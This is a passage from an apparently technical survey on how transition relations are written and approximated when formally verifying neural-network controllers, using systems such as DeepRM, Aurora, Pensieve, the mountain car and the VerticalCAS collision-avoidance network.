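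DeepRM's state is an image that shows which resources are in use and what the waiting jobs require. With two resources and a queue of five jobs, the image contains at least 2,400 numbers. But the network has only 20 neurons, so one decision involves at most about a million combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, and whiRL checked each property in seconds.

The transition relation T has one rule for each type of action. When DeepRM starts a job, the job leaves the queue and the resources change accordingly. When DeepRM waits, the queue stays the same and the resource allocation changes. The rule for waiting doesn't allow new jobs to arrive, so T omits some of the system's real transitions if jobs can join the queue during a wait.

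The rule for starting a job does not cover a job that does not fit. Properties 3 and 4 fail exactly when DeepRM tries to start a job on a full cluster, which is such a case. The real scheduler must handle the request somehow, perhaps by rejecting it and letting time pass. Without a rule for this, a query at k = 2 or more may have no next state to examine. The published counterexamples do not depend on this rule, since they have k = 1 and contain no transition.

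It is unclear which of the four DeepRM properties whiRL verified. Eliyahu and colleagues write that it verified property 1 and found counterexamples to the other three, but they describe the verified result as a proof that DeepRM starts a single large job when all resources are free, which is property 2. Either the number or the description is wrong, so a reader cannot tell whether DeepRM may leave an empty cluster idle or only a half-empty one. Amir and colleagues later restate the properties and number them differently, so their list does not resolve the discrepancy.

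### When the verified controller is not the deployed one

Even a perfect T describes only the controller that the solver receives. The original Aurora uses the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth function that Marabou does not support. Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network, which then earned similar rewards. Networks with similar rewards can still behave differently on some histories, and a single unusual history can determine whether a property holds. The verdicts therefore apply to the retrained network, and the straightforward remedy is to deploy that network.

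Pensieve and DeepRM originally chose actions at random according to probabilities computed by their networks. Eliyahu and colleagues trained variants that act deterministically. For the original versions, letting T allow every action with a probability above zero would usually make T independent of the network, because softmax, the usual function for turning a network's scores into probabilities, gives every action a positive probability. Requiring a minimum probability, such as 1%, would make T depend on the network again, but a pass would not cover actions below that threshold. Properties that compare the probabilities themselves, like the one Amir and colleagues proved for DeepRM, avoid this problem.

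Some differences can be corrected in T. Deployed systems may contain handwritten rules that override the network in certain situations, and Eliyahu and colleagues note that T can include these rules. They caution readers about their negative results partly because some of the systems they examined already have such safeguards.

Arithmetic is another source of error. The queries treat states and actions as real numbers, but deployed code uses floating-point numbers and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

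Such differences matter most when a property depends on an exact value. Under Aurora's property 1, a state is bad only if the output is exactly 0. An output of one billionth is therefore acceptable, but rounding can change it to 0, or change 0 to it. Yang and colleagues require that the output not be approximately 0, which is also closer to what an engineer would want. Whoever writes T can also add a tolerance to N(x), but it covers rounding only if the rounding error has a proven bound. Many solvers also compute in floating point, and changing T can't correct their errors.

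### How later tools ask for the relation

A whiRL user writes constraints through the programming interface of the underlying verifier. Reinfier has its own Python-like specification language, DRLP. A DRLP script lists the assumptions after @Pre and the expected result after @Exp. The inputs form a table with one row per state, so x[i] and x[i+1] are always consecutive states. This notation avoids the confusion in whiRL's toy formula. Yang and colleagues use a very similar system as their example.

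They divide the assumptions into bounds on the state, the initial condition, the transition relation and other conditions that belong to a particular property. This makes T easier to find and review, but the solver treats all four groups alike, so a line under "other conditions" excludes runs just as a line in T does.

DRLP requires every line in a block to hold unless the user marks the block with the keyword "orange", in which case one line is enough. If the user lists two possible responses of the environment without this keyword, T allows only steps that satisfy both, and there may be no such steps.

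Reinfier can also vary a number in the script to find the value at which the verdict changes, which is how Yang and colleagues found the threshold of 50.11 for Aurora. This helps with constants that have no firm justification, such as the limits that define excellent conditions for Aurora, which Eliyahu and colleagues call "fairly ad hoc". An author could apply the same search to the width of T. Widening T can only add violating runs, so the verdict changes at most once. In the small system, the requirement x < 3 holds as long as the disturbance stays below 1 in either direction, so it would still hold if the assumed limit were off by almost 0.5.

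The *Reinfier* software package uses k-induction by default and has a separate command for bounded model checking. T must be written more carefully for k-induction. If T allows an impossible step from an unreachable state, that step cannot change the result of a bounded check, but it can prevent a proof by induction, because the induction query may start from such a state.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Reinfier alone does not handle randomness or unknown environments in properties that span several steps. They suggest over-approximating the randomness and modeling the unknown environment, so the user still has to do the hardest part of writing T.

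Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, separate the environment from the controller more clearly. The user supplies a function τ(x, a) that gives the set of possible next states after action a in state x, and another function o(x) that gives what the controller observes. The controller may have a memory h, as recurrent networks do. Its network r takes the observation and the memory, and returns an action and an updated memory. A complete step from (x, h) to (x', h') then satisfies:

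(a, h') = r(o(x), h) ∧ x' ∈ τ(x, a)

The user writes only the environment's part, and the framework provides the link to the network. The state must include the memory because the same observation can lead to different actions. If T let the memory take any value at each step, it would allow actions that the controller's real history rules out. Separating the environment from the network would also help with Aurora, since the sending rate can belong to the environment's state even though the network never observes it. The same scheme works for systems with several controllers, where τ takes one action from each as input.

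Hosseini and colleagues require τ, o, r and the initial states to be describable by finitely many linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". They point out that linear approximations can come as close as desired to a nonlinear system. For a pass to be sound, though, τ has to include the approximation error as a margin, because even a relation that differs from the true one by only 0.001 may exclude real steps.

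The paper gives two methods for solving the resulting queries. The exact method translates the query into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The faster method carries bounds on the state from one step to the next and returns either "true" or "unknown".

The faster method can be inconclusive even when T is exact. In the small system, x₂ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so N(x₂) lies between 0.5 and 1. Adding these ranges and the disturbance gives an upper bound of 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 3 for x₃, which is not enough to prove x < 3. The interval calculation ignores that N(x₂) is 0.5 when x₂ is 1.5. The exact method accounts for this and gives the true maximum of 2.5.

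## Enlarging the relation and controlling false alarms

A pass on an over-approximation also applies to the real system, so authors who cannot write the true relation exactly usually try to enclose it. The enclosure must include every real step and should add few impossible ones, because each impossible step can cause a false alarm about a true property. Authors mainly enlarge T in three places: the controller's output, the environment's equations and the list of inputs.

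### Bounding the controller on cells

Copying a large network k times may produce a query that no solver can finish. A cheaper relation divides the state space into cells and records for each cell c a set A(c) that contains every action the controller takes there. From any state in the cell, T then allows any action in A(c). For the small system this gives:

x ∈ c ∧ x' = x + u + d, for some cell c, some u in A(c) and some d from −0.5 to 0.5

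A verifier computes each A(c) by examining a single decision, and the bounded query no longer contains the network.

In the small system, the action is 1 everywhere below x = 1, so one cell describes that part exactly. Divide the rest, from 1 to 4, into half-open cells of width w, each running from some a up to but not including a + w. (The end point 4 can join the last cell, since no run in these examples reaches it.) N falls as x rises, so its highest value on the cell is N(a) = 2 − a. The state itself is below a + w. The next state is therefore below

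(a + w) + (2 − a) + 0.5 = 2.5 + w

The true maximum is 2.5, so the cells add at most w to it.

With w = 1, the requirement x < 3 fails. The solver can report the run 0, 1.5, 3.0, because 1.5 lies in the cell from 1 to 2, where T allows actions up to 1. But N(1.5) is 0.5, so from 1.5 the real system can reach at most 2.5. With w = 0.5, which takes six cells, every next state is below 3 and the requirement holds at every depth. Lowering the limit to 2.6 requires w = 0.1 and thirty cells. Halving the margin between the limit and 2.5 doubles the number of cells. With n state variables, halving the cell width in every direction multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ.

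*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) goes further and makes the cells the states of the model. For each cell, the method computes a region that contains all possible next states and counts every cell that touches this region as reachable. Rounding up to whole cells adds a second error. Suppose the small system has nine cells of width 1/3 above 1, and the requirement is x < 2.9. The check passes if the solver tracks x itself, because the next state stays below 2.84, but it fails if the solver tracks only cells, because the whole cell from 2.67 to 3 then counts as reachable.

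One of Julian and Kochenderfer's test cases is the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills before it can climb out. The controller pushes left, pushes right or does nothing. They wanted to prove that the car reaches the top from every starting position and speed. A cell that can lead back to itself prevents such a proof, because the model then allows the car to stay in that cell forever. They split each such cell until the resulting cells no longer overlapped their own successors. Most of the splitting was at low speeds, where the car's position hardly changes from one step to the next, and the final partition had 341,523 cells.

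The action sets were computed in three ways. ReluVal, a verifier that propagates bounds through the network, found 344,127 pairs of a cell and a possible action in 73 seconds. Reluplex, a solver of the same family as Marabou, took almost 16 hours and reported three more pairs, which only enlarge T slightly, because their actions actually occur just outside the cell. Running the network on 100 random points per cell missed one real action, which is enough to make a later passing result unreliable.

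At most 2,604 cells, less than 1% of the total, have more than one possible action. In all the others, the controller's part is exact, so any excess comes from bounding the car's motion and rounding to whole cells.

When Julian and Kochenderfer added a disturbance to the car's engine force, the proof succeeded for disturbances up to 0.25. In 10,000 simulations with the disturbance always working against the engine, the car reached the top at every level below 0.5. Between 0.25 and 0.5, a failed proof may be a real failure or a false alarm, and the method provides no way to determine which. Julian and Kochenderfer expect smaller cells to narrow this gap.

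### Enclosing nonlinear equations

Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, keep the ReLU network exact and enlarge the environment's part of T instead. Their algorithm first breaks each equation into single operations and gives every intermediate result its own variable. It then replaces each nonlinear operation with an upper and a lower bound. For a pendulum with angle θ, angular velocity ω, motor torque u, mass m, length ℓ and time step τ, the new velocity is

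ω' = ω + τ((g/ℓ) sin θ + u/(mℓ²))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. OVERT puts a variable v in place of sin θ and requires only that L(θ) ≤ v ≤ U(θ), where L and U consist of straight segments. It rewrites a product xy as exp(log x + log y), after shifting both factors to make them positive, and then bounds the exponential and the logarithms.

Where a curve bends upwards, a line segment between two of its points lies above it and a tangent lies below it. Where it bends downwards, the reverse is true. OVERT joins several such segments and places the breakpoints to minimize the area between the bound and the curve. For x² between 0 and 2, a single upper segment, the line 2x, is 1 too high in the middle. Two segments reduce the largest error to 0.25, and four reduce it to 0.0625.

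Doubling the number of segments divides the error by four, while doubling the number of cells in the small system only halves it. Segments do better because their slope preserves some of the link between input and output, whereas a cell allows every action recorded in it at every state it contains. In the small system, the line u = 2 − x describes the controller exactly on the whole range from 1 to 4.

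Each extra segment gives the solver another either-or choice. Sidrane and colleagues write their queries as mixed-integer programs, with a 0-or-1 variable for each choice. They used enough segments to keep the relative error of each bound below 2%. In their experiments, the running time depended much more on the choices from the network than on those from the bounds, so making the bounds on the dynamics more precise added fairly little running time.

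The resulting T contains R only if the bounds used to build it are valid. A bound on sin θ is valid only for a particular range of θ, so OVERT itself computes a range for every step of the run, one step at a time. If an engineer fixed one range by hand, T could exclude real steps as soon as a run left that range. Rounding errors could also push a bound across the curve, so OVERT moves every bound outwards by a small amount.

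The pendulum obeys a differential equation, which Sidrane and colleagues approximate using Euler's method with steps of 0.1 seconds. Their T encloses those numerical steps, but an actual pendulum moves slightly differently. A pass therefore applies to the actual pendulum only if T also includes a margin for that difference.

### Dropping inputs

whiRL 2.0 lets the user remove input fields from the model, as described earlier. This amounts to using a single cell that covers a field's whole range, and it offers only two levels of precision for each field, present or absent. If the reduced query returns a spurious counterexample, Amir and colleagues have the tool solve the original query, so an unlucky choice of field costs the time of both.

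Whether a field can be removed from the state depends on the property. Suppose the small system's state again holds the previous value p and the current value q. If the requirement is q < 3, p can be removed because neither the controller nor the definition of a bad state uses it. But if the requirement limits the rise from p to q, removing p makes the check fail immediately.

When a property passes after a field is removed, the engineer also learns that the property doesn't depend on that field. For example, if a property of Aurora passed without the five oldest of its ten sets of measurements, the property would depend only on the five most recent. Amir and colleagues rely on the user to choose the fields, and argue that this is practical because controllers for computer networks have few kinds of input, each with a clear meaning. They used the technique on Pensieve and DeepRM but not on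 Aurora.

### Replaying a counterexample

An engineer can replay a counterexample from an enlarged T in two ways. The first is to check each reported step by running the real controller on the current state and testing whether any response the environment can actually give leads to the next reported state. In the run 0, 1.5, 3.0, the second step fails this test because it would require a disturbance of 1.

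The other way is to run the real system from the reported initial state with the reported disturbances. Here both disturbances are 0.5, and the real system goes through 0, 1.5 and 2.5, which does not violate x < 3. If the requirement had been x < 2.4 and the solver had reported the same run, its last step would still be impossible, but the real system would violate the requirement by reaching 2.5. An engineer who checked only the reported steps would have discarded a useful counterexample. If neither replay shows a real violation, that rules out only those two runs, and another run may still violate the requirement.

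Sidrane and colleagues suggest using a reported run to start an execution of the original system. They expect the execution to differ very little from the reported run because OVERT's bounds are so tight. That is reasonable when the run goes far beyond the limit, but if it only just crosses, a tiny difference can determine whether the violation is real.

Replay also requires some knowledge of R. The engineer can always check the controller's part of a step by running the network, and the pendulum's equation can settle the environment's part. But no equation determines which delays can follow a given sending rate on the Internet. A recording of the same step would prove that it is possible, but the lack of a recording is little evidence that it is impossible. Replay can therefore remove the extra steps that an author added to a known relation, but an engineer still has to judge the steps that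 nobody knows to be possible or impossible.

### Refining T where the run fails

Edmund Clarke and colleagues turned solving and replaying into an automatic procedure in 2000, under the name counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It starts from a coarse over-approximation and works as follows:

1. Solve the query with the current T. If it passes, the property holds for the real system at that depth.
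2. Replay the counterexample. If the real system can produce it, the property is false.
3. Otherwise, locate the first step that the real system cannot take.
4. Make T more precise at that point, for example by splitting a cell, adding a segment to a bound or restoring a field.
5. Solve the query again.

Every version of T must still contain R, so a pass in any round is as reliable as a pass in the first.

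In the small system, the cells initially have width 1 and the requirement is x < 3. At depth 3 the solver returns the trace 0, 1.5, 3.0, and replay shows that the step from 1.5 to 3.0 is impossible. Splitting the cell [1, 2] at 1.5 lowers the highest action available there to its true value of 0.5, and the query then passes at depth 3.

At depth 4 the solver returns the run 0, 1.5, 2.5, 3.0. The first two steps are real. The third uses the action 0, which is correct at x = 2 but not at x = 2.5, where N is −0.5. Splitting the cell from 2 to 3 at 2.5 removes this run as well. No state below 3 then leads to a state of 3 or more, which proves the requirement for every depth. The partition has five cells above 1 instead of six, because the cell from 3 to 4 never needed splitting. The saving grows with precision. For the limit of 2.6, sixteen narrow cells up to 2.6 and one wide cell beyond it are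 enough, instead of thirty narrow ones.

Locating the error is harder when the model tracks only groups of states. In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent and Hoffmann (2021) group states by which conditions on a list they satisfy, such as x = 7 or x ≤ y. The model has a step from one group to another if a solver finds a state in the first from which the controller's choice leads into the second. These tests include the network and take a lot of computation, so the algorithm first tries easier ones, such as tests that leave out the network. If an easier test finds no step, the full test is unnecessary.

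A path in such a model can be impossible in the real system even when each of its steps matches a real one. The earlier example divides the small system's states into low (0 to 1), middle (above 1 and up to 2) and high (above 2), and only some low states lead to high ones. The model therefore allows a run from the initial state 0 straight to a high state, which the real system cannot take. To detect this, replay has to track the set of all real states that match the path so far, until that set is empty. Refinement then separates the states that the run can reach from those that could have continued it. Here it splits the low group at 0.5, since only states above 0.5 can get past 2 in one step.

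Vinzent and Hoffmann assume that the user supplies the conditions and leave automatic refinement to future work. They call this far from trivial for neural controllers, because new conditions should ideally separate regions in which the network behaves differently. Julian and Kochenderfer use a simpler rule for the mountain car, based on finding cells that lead to themselves, which needs no counterexample.

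Refinement must end for a system with finitely many states, because there are finitely many ways to divide them. With real-valued states, it may continue forever. For example, the small system always satisfies x ≤ 2.5. But however narrow the cell that begins at 1, the solver can combine a state slightly above 1 with the action N(1) = 1 and a disturbance of 0.5 to reach a state slightly above 2.5. Each split brings this false alarm closer to 2.5 but doesn't remove it.

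Refinement by halving succeeds for any limit above 2.5, because such a limit leaves a margin and a cell no wider than the margin cannot cause a violation. When there is no margin, a different kind of bound may help more than further splitting. For example, the sloping line u = 2 − x proves x ≤ 2.5 immediately.

### How errors grow from step to step

A small error in each step can become a large one by the end of a run. Suppose the bounds add an error of at most e per step, and the system can increase the distance between two states by a factor of at most L per step. After k steps the total error can reach

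e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

If L is 1, the total after k steps is ke. If L is 2, the total after ten steps is 1,023e. If L is below 1, the total never exceeds e/(1 − L). The small system has L = 0 above x = 1, because x + N(x) is always 2 there. This is why cells of width w add at most w to the maximum, even after a thousand steps.

The method of calculation can spoil this if the solver passes only a lower and an upper bound from each step to the next, because it then loses the link between state and action. That is why the faster method of Hosseini and colleagues gives an upper bound of 3 for x₃. One step later the bounds are −1 and 4.5, although the real system's fourth state always lies between 1.5 and 2.5. With several state variables, the method loses further precision because a box around the reachable states includes combinations of values that never occur together, and the next box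 has to cover everything that follows from them.

Sidrane and colleagues compare computing a new box after every step, which is fast but loose, with writing out all the steps as one formula, which keeps every link between them but grows with each step. OVERT combines the two by using boxes for most steps and computing a tight set from the full formula every few steps. On the pendulum, boxes alone were too loose to prove that the angle stays above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps. Adding tight sets at steps 10, 20 and 25 made the proof possible, but raised the running time for a controller with 100 neurons from less than 4 minutes to just under 12.

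They also let the solver search directly for a violation, as a bounded model checker does. OVERT still uses boxes to find the ranges for its bounds, but not to represent the run itself. Two of their problems allowed a comparison with other tools, each with a limit of 12 hours:

| Problem | dReal | NNV | OVERT, reachable sets | OVERT, direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 50 neurons, 25 steps | No answer | Not proved after 483 s | Proved in 99 s | Proved in 77 s |
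| Cart with a rotating weight, 75 neurons, 15 steps | Proved in 12,655 s | No answer | Proved in 232 s | Proved in 79 s |

dReal is a general solver for nonlinear arithmetic, and NNV computes reachable sets for neural controllers. During the first 20 steps of the pendulum problem, NNV's sets were up to 10,000 times as wide as OVERT's. On the cart it was tracking nearly two million separate pieces by the eighth step. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both, since neither was designed for these problems: Sidrane and colleagues had to write a translation for dReal and add support for discrete time steps to NNV.

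Direct search had its greatest advantage on the cart with a 300-neuron controller, where it took less than 9 minutes and computing the reachable sets took more than 18 hours. Reachable sets are still useful when an engineer has several questions about the same system, because the same sets can be used to answer them all. They can also refute a property. In another problem, a car had to reach a goal region within ten steps, but the enlarged sets never touched that region, which proves that the car misses it from every starting state considered.

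Sidrane and colleagues took their systems from the 2020 round of ARCH-COMP, a regular competition for verification tools. The timings are useful for comparing methods on the same problem but are too old to show which tool is fastest now.

### The price of precision in two aircraft studies

The largest of these experiments concern VerticalCAS, an experimental system loosely modelled on airliners' collision avoidance software. A neural network chooses one of nine advisories every second, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". The unsafe event is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

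Julian and Kochenderfer used 3.65 million cells. Testing each of the nine advisories in every cell took 32.8 million Reluplex queries and 175 hours of processor time. They proved that no near collision can occur in encounters that start 40 seconds before the aircraft meet, with no advisory in force, provided that the other aircraft flies level and the pilot's accelerations stay within set limits. For an ordinary advisory, the pilot must accelerate at a quarter to a third of g. When they allowed accelerations of up to half of g, the reachable cells overlapped the unsafe region and the proof failed.

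The proof also failed when Julian and Kochenderfer let the pilot respond up to three seconds late. An overlap between enlarged sets does not prove that a collision can happen, but they describe how one could. The pilot is still following an old advisory to climb when the system advises a descent. The system then switches to advising a climb, and the pilot belatedly begins to descend. Adding a rule that stops the system from reversing its advice more than once restored the proof.

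A yes-or-no check fails even if a collision requires an extremely unlikely series of accelerations. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) therefore assigns probabilities to the accelerations and computes an upper bound on the probability of a near collision. For each cell, it assumes the worst action the network could take there, and for each acceleration, the worst cell it could lead to. Too much overapproximation then makes the bound too high to be useful.

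They reduced the first kind of excess by choosing the cells adaptively. The procedure starts with one cell for the whole state space and splits a cell only if the network can give more than one advisory in it. Before calling the verifier, it runs the network at the cell's corners, because differing advisories there are enough to show that the cell needs splitting. The full partition took 656 seconds, compared with an estimated 16,000 seconds for a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

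But the resulting bound on the probability was 1, which is no guarantee at all. The remaining excess came from the assumption about the worst next cell. Katz and colleagues then also split cells whose possible successors had very different collision probabilities, with these results for another aircraft descending at a fixed 90 feet per second:

| Cells split where | Threshold | Cells | Time | Bound on the probability |
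|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisories differ | None | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Successors also differ | 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| Successors also differ | 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Successors also differ | 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Successors differ, or the advisories' risks differ | 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

At first, doubling the number of cells brought no improvement, and the last improvement was small but quadrupled the time. So the number of cells matters less than their placement. A uniform grid of the smallest cells would have needed 236 million cells, about twenty times as many as in the last row.

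For the full problem, in which the other aircraft can have any vertical speed in the model's range, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores and gave a bound of 0.0605. This is not an estimate of the risk in actual flight, because Katz and colleagues used a deliberately pessimistic model in which the pilot accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time after an advisory to climb or descend. They warn that the method suits controllers with only a few inputs, because the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

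### Training a controller that needs no bounds

Many tools enlarge T twice, once for the network and once for the environment. Tian, Zhi and colleagues avoid enlarging it for the network in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (NeurIPS 2023) by changing the controller before training. They divide the state space into regions and train a network that outputs the coefficients of a linear function for each region. The action is that function applied to the current state. After training, they read off the functions, which describe the controller exactly, so only the environment's equations still need bounds.

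They compared their tool, LinCon, with two others, Polar and Verisig 2.0, which enclose ordinary networks between bounds. LinCon verified all 26 test cases, drawn from eight control tasks, and Polar verified 20. Verisig 2.0 cannot handle ReLU networks, so only 14 cases applied to it, and it verified 9 of them. On a single core, LinCon was up to 55 times as fast as Polar and up to 439 times as fast as Verisig 2.0. On a quadrotor with twelve state variables, LinCon computed 15 steps in 1,054 seconds, while the other tools had completed only two steps when they reached their two-hour limit.

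However, LinCon verified the specially trained controllers, while the other tools verified conventional networks trained for the same tasks to the same reward threshold. The results therefore support a choice of design but don't help an engineer who has to verify an existing network. Tian and colleagues also report that the cart-pole needed 16 regions but the quadrotor needed only one, so a single linear function of the state was enough to control it. Much of the speed on that task may come from the controller's simplicity.

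A drawback of the regions is that the action can jump where two of them meet. Tian and colleagues tested the effect of this by adding random noise to the controller's input states, and found that its rewards fell about as much as those of a conventional network. Training took somewhat longer, for example 871 seconds instead of 782 for the quadrotor.

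## Shrinking the relation to find violations faster

An engineer who suspects a fault in a controller can still find a real violation with a relation that leaves out some real steps, as long as it allows no impossible ones. Engineers usually leave steps out to save time. They add a condition to T, called a restriction, hoping that the solver can search what remains much faster.

### How a restriction saves time

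Fixing one input of the controller removes an unknown from every state of the run, so a query at k = 8 has eight fewer free variables. A restriction also narrows the ranges that verifiers compute for each neuron before searching. Suppose the input t of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the output is t, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. The solver has to consider both cases only when l < 0 < u. A restriction that settles ten such undecided ReLUs divides the maximum number of case combinations by 1,024.

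Narrower ranges help even when a ReLU stays undecided. Akintunde and colleagues describe the output r to a mixed-integer solver with a variable δ that is either 0 or 1:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ t, r ≤ uδ, r ≤ t − l(1 − δ)

Setting δ to 1 forces r = t, and setting it to 0 forces r = 0. Solvers of this kind usually start with an easier problem in which δ can take any value from 0 to 1, which lets r be as large as u(t − l)/(u − l). At t = 0, where the true output is 0, this limit is 5 if l = −10 and u = 10, but only 0.5 if l = −1 and u = 1. The narrower the range from l to u, the more often the solver can discard a whole group of cases from the easier problem alone.

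In the small system, the input of the ReLU is x − 1. With every disturbance allowed, x₂ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the second ReLU is undecided. If a restriction keeps d between 0 and 0.5, x₂ is at least 1 and only the case x₃ = 2 + d remains. The following table shows what several restrictions do to the requirement x < 2.4 at depth 3:

| Disturbances allowed | Possible values of x₃ | Result | Cases to examine |
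|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 (exact) | 1 to 2.5 | Violation | 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 2 to 2.5 | Violation | 1 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 1 to 2 | Pass | 1 |
| Only 0 | 2 | Pass | 1 |
| Only −0.5 and 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 | Violation | 4 |

Both passes are wrong about the real system, and checking to a greater depth does not correct them. With d = 0, for example, the only run is 0, 1, 2, 2 and so on, which never reaches 2.4. With the two extreme disturbances, the solver finds the run 0, 1.5, 2.5, which the real system can produce.

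Extreme disturbances are often a good choice because, as long as the same ReLUs stay active, each state is a linear function of the disturbances and so is largest at an end of their range. But if the active ReLUs change within the range, the largest state can come from a disturbance inside it. Suppose the controller were twice as steep above 1, so that N(x) = 1 − 2 ReLU(x − 1). From x₂ = 1 the system could then reach 2.5, while from 0.5 or 1.5 it could reach only 2. Sampling only the extreme disturbances would miss the violation at depth 3 and find it at depth 4, with the run 0, 0.5, 1, 2.5. Adding d = 0 to the sample would reveal it at depth 3.

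Extremes also miss violations when the bad states lie between the values they produce. In the original small system, they lead only to multiples of 0.5. A check that x stays out of the range from 0.6 to 0.9 would therefore pass at every depth, although a disturbance of −0.3 in the first step takes the real system to 0.7.

### When a restriction costs time

The last row of the table has more cases than the exact relation. A continuous disturbance adds one variable per step, but no either-or choice. Sampling the disturbance at two values adds a choice at every step, which makes 4 combinations at depth 3 and 1,024 at depth 11. If the initial state is also fixed, one can run the controller once for each combination instead of using a solver.

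A restriction can also remove the violations that are easiest to find. A solver can stop at the first violation, but it must rule out every case before returning UNSAT. The full query may therefore find a violation within seconds, while the restricted one runs for hours and returns an UNSAT result that doesn't cover the excluded steps. If the restriction conflicts with the rest of T, no runs remain, and the query returns UNSAT whether or not the full system has a violation.

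Akintunde and colleagues measured both effects with their tool VENMAS. It can put all the environment's responses into a single query, or write a separate query for each sequence of responses. Each separate query is a restricted one that allows a single response per step. A violation in any of them refutes the property, and the property passes if all of them pass. They tested the slippery grid described earlier and VerticalCAS, the collision avoidance system, with a limit of one hour:

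| Property | Result | Single query | Separate queries, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: avoid the holes for 8 steps | Holds | 3,476 s | 10.3 s |
| Grid: avoid the holes for 10 steps | Holds | No answer | 111 s |
| Grid: reach the goal safely at step 8 | Fails | 8.7 s | 0.35 s |
| Aircraft: stay more than 100 feet apart vertically after 10 steps, from a descent of 19.5 feet per second | Holds | 0.48 s | 170 s |

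Akintunde and colleagues attribute the difference on the grid to loose bounds. Nine numbers represent the position, with a 1 for the occupied tile and a 0 for each of the others. A move down from the middle tile can end on any of three tiles, so the single query lets each of their numbers range from 0 to 1. These ranges include combinations that correspond to no position, and they become looser as the tool passes them through the network at each step. Each separate query fixes every position exactly. For the holes, VENMAS could discard all the separate queries by comparing their bounds with the property, without giving any to the solver.

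For the aircraft, the bounds of the single query were still tight after ten steps, so splitting it did not help. Three responses per step give 59,049 sequences over ten steps, and the time for the separate queries rose from 15 seconds at eight steps to 48 at nine and 170 at ten. Splitting did help for some descents near the boundary between safe and unsafe. From 40.5 feet per second, nine steps took 0.5 seconds with separate queries and 59 seconds with the single query, probably because one of the first sequences checked contained a violation.

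These 2021 timings suggest that restricting the environment saves the most time when its responses differ so much that bounds covering all of them are loose. Solving only a few of the separate queries saves even more time, but it can only refute the property, not prove it.

The aircraft results also depend on a sample. When the aircraft is not yet climbing or descending as advised, the pilot can accelerate at any rate from g/4 to g/3, but Akintunde and colleagues allow only g/4, 7g/24 and g/3. In one violation, the aircraft starts 129 feet above the other one and descends at 22.5 feet per second. VerticalCAS advises a climb three times in a row, the pilot accelerates at g/4 each time, and after three seconds the vertical separation is 97.7 feet. This violation also exists in the model with the full range of rates, since that range includes g/4. At 7g/24, the same advisories would have left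 about 104 feet, so a check with only the middle value could have missed it. When the check finds no violation, the result covers only pilots who use the three sampled rates.

### Looking for loops of one shape

To refute a liveness property of Aurora, Eliyahu and colleagues search for loops of a fixed length, in which the history repeats as described earlier. Their query requires the run to return to its first state, whereas the general query also accepts a run that enters a loop later.

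Searching only for loops through the first state misses no violations in Aurora, because all its states are initial and a run can start anywhere on a loop. In a system with few initial states, the same search can miss many violations. Suppose the small system must eventually reach a state with x ≥ 2.2. The run 0, 1.5, 1.5 violates this requirement because the system can stay at 1.5 forever. The search would miss this violation because the system never returns to 0.

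A search for loops of a given length also covers loops whose length divides it, because a shorter loop can be repeated. For example, a search for length 6 covers loops of length 1, 2 and 3, but loops of length 4 and 5 need separate searches.

Restricting the history to a single repeated value is riskier. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data and looked for histories of heavy packet loss after which a copy fails to lower its rate. For some copies, the highest sending ratio in every such history was at least twice the lowest. The two are equal in a constant history, so a search restricted to constant histories would have found no fault in those copies.

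### Pensieve's fixed parameter

Eliyahu and colleagues kept one of Pensieve's dependent quantities constant so that Marabou could encode the chunk size s = ct, where c is the throughput and t the download time. If t is always 2 seconds, for example, the equation becomes s = 2c, which is linear. They don't state which quantity they kept constant or at what value.

The passes for property 2 (slow downloads) at k = 2 to 8 therefore cover only videos in which the fixed quantity stays constant. If that quantity was the download time, they exclude every connection where changes in speed make some chunks take longer than others.

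Fixing a value cannot introduce spurious counterexamples to property 1, but the counterexamples may still contain the impossible buffer changes described earlier. Because T omits some real transitions and allows some impossible ones, neither verdict, violation or no violation, applies to the real system without a further check.

Two separate relations would solve this. To confirm property 1's failure, an engineer could keep the download time fixed and add the missing rule for the buffer b:

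b' = max(b − t, 0) + 4

Any remaining violation then contains no impossible buffer changes. To prove property 2, the engineer could let size, throughput and download time all vary and drop the equation between them. This relation is larger than the real one, but Marabou can encode it. If the property still passes, it holds for every combination within the chosen limits. If it fails, piecewise-linear bounds on the product would exclude many of the impossible combinations.

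Amir and colleagues later reported a proof of property 2 for download times between 4 and 15 seconds. But each query uses one download time for all eight chunks in the history, and the queries test only 111 times, spaced 0.1 seconds apart. The proof therefore does not cover a history in which downloads alternate between 5 and 12 seconds, or one in which they all take 4.05 seconds. An engineer could cover the times between samples by showing that the winning resolution's lead at each sampled time is larger than the scores can change before the next one, but histories with mixed download times would still need a separate proof.

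The two versions of the property also differ. Eliyahu and colleagues count any choice above the lowest resolution as bad. The formula that Amir and colleagues give only requires some other resolution to outscore the highest one, so Pensieve could still choose the second highest on a slow connection.

Nobody can say how much time the fixed value saved Eliyahu and colleagues, since Marabou could not accept the unrestricted query at all.

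### Letting the proof choose what to relax

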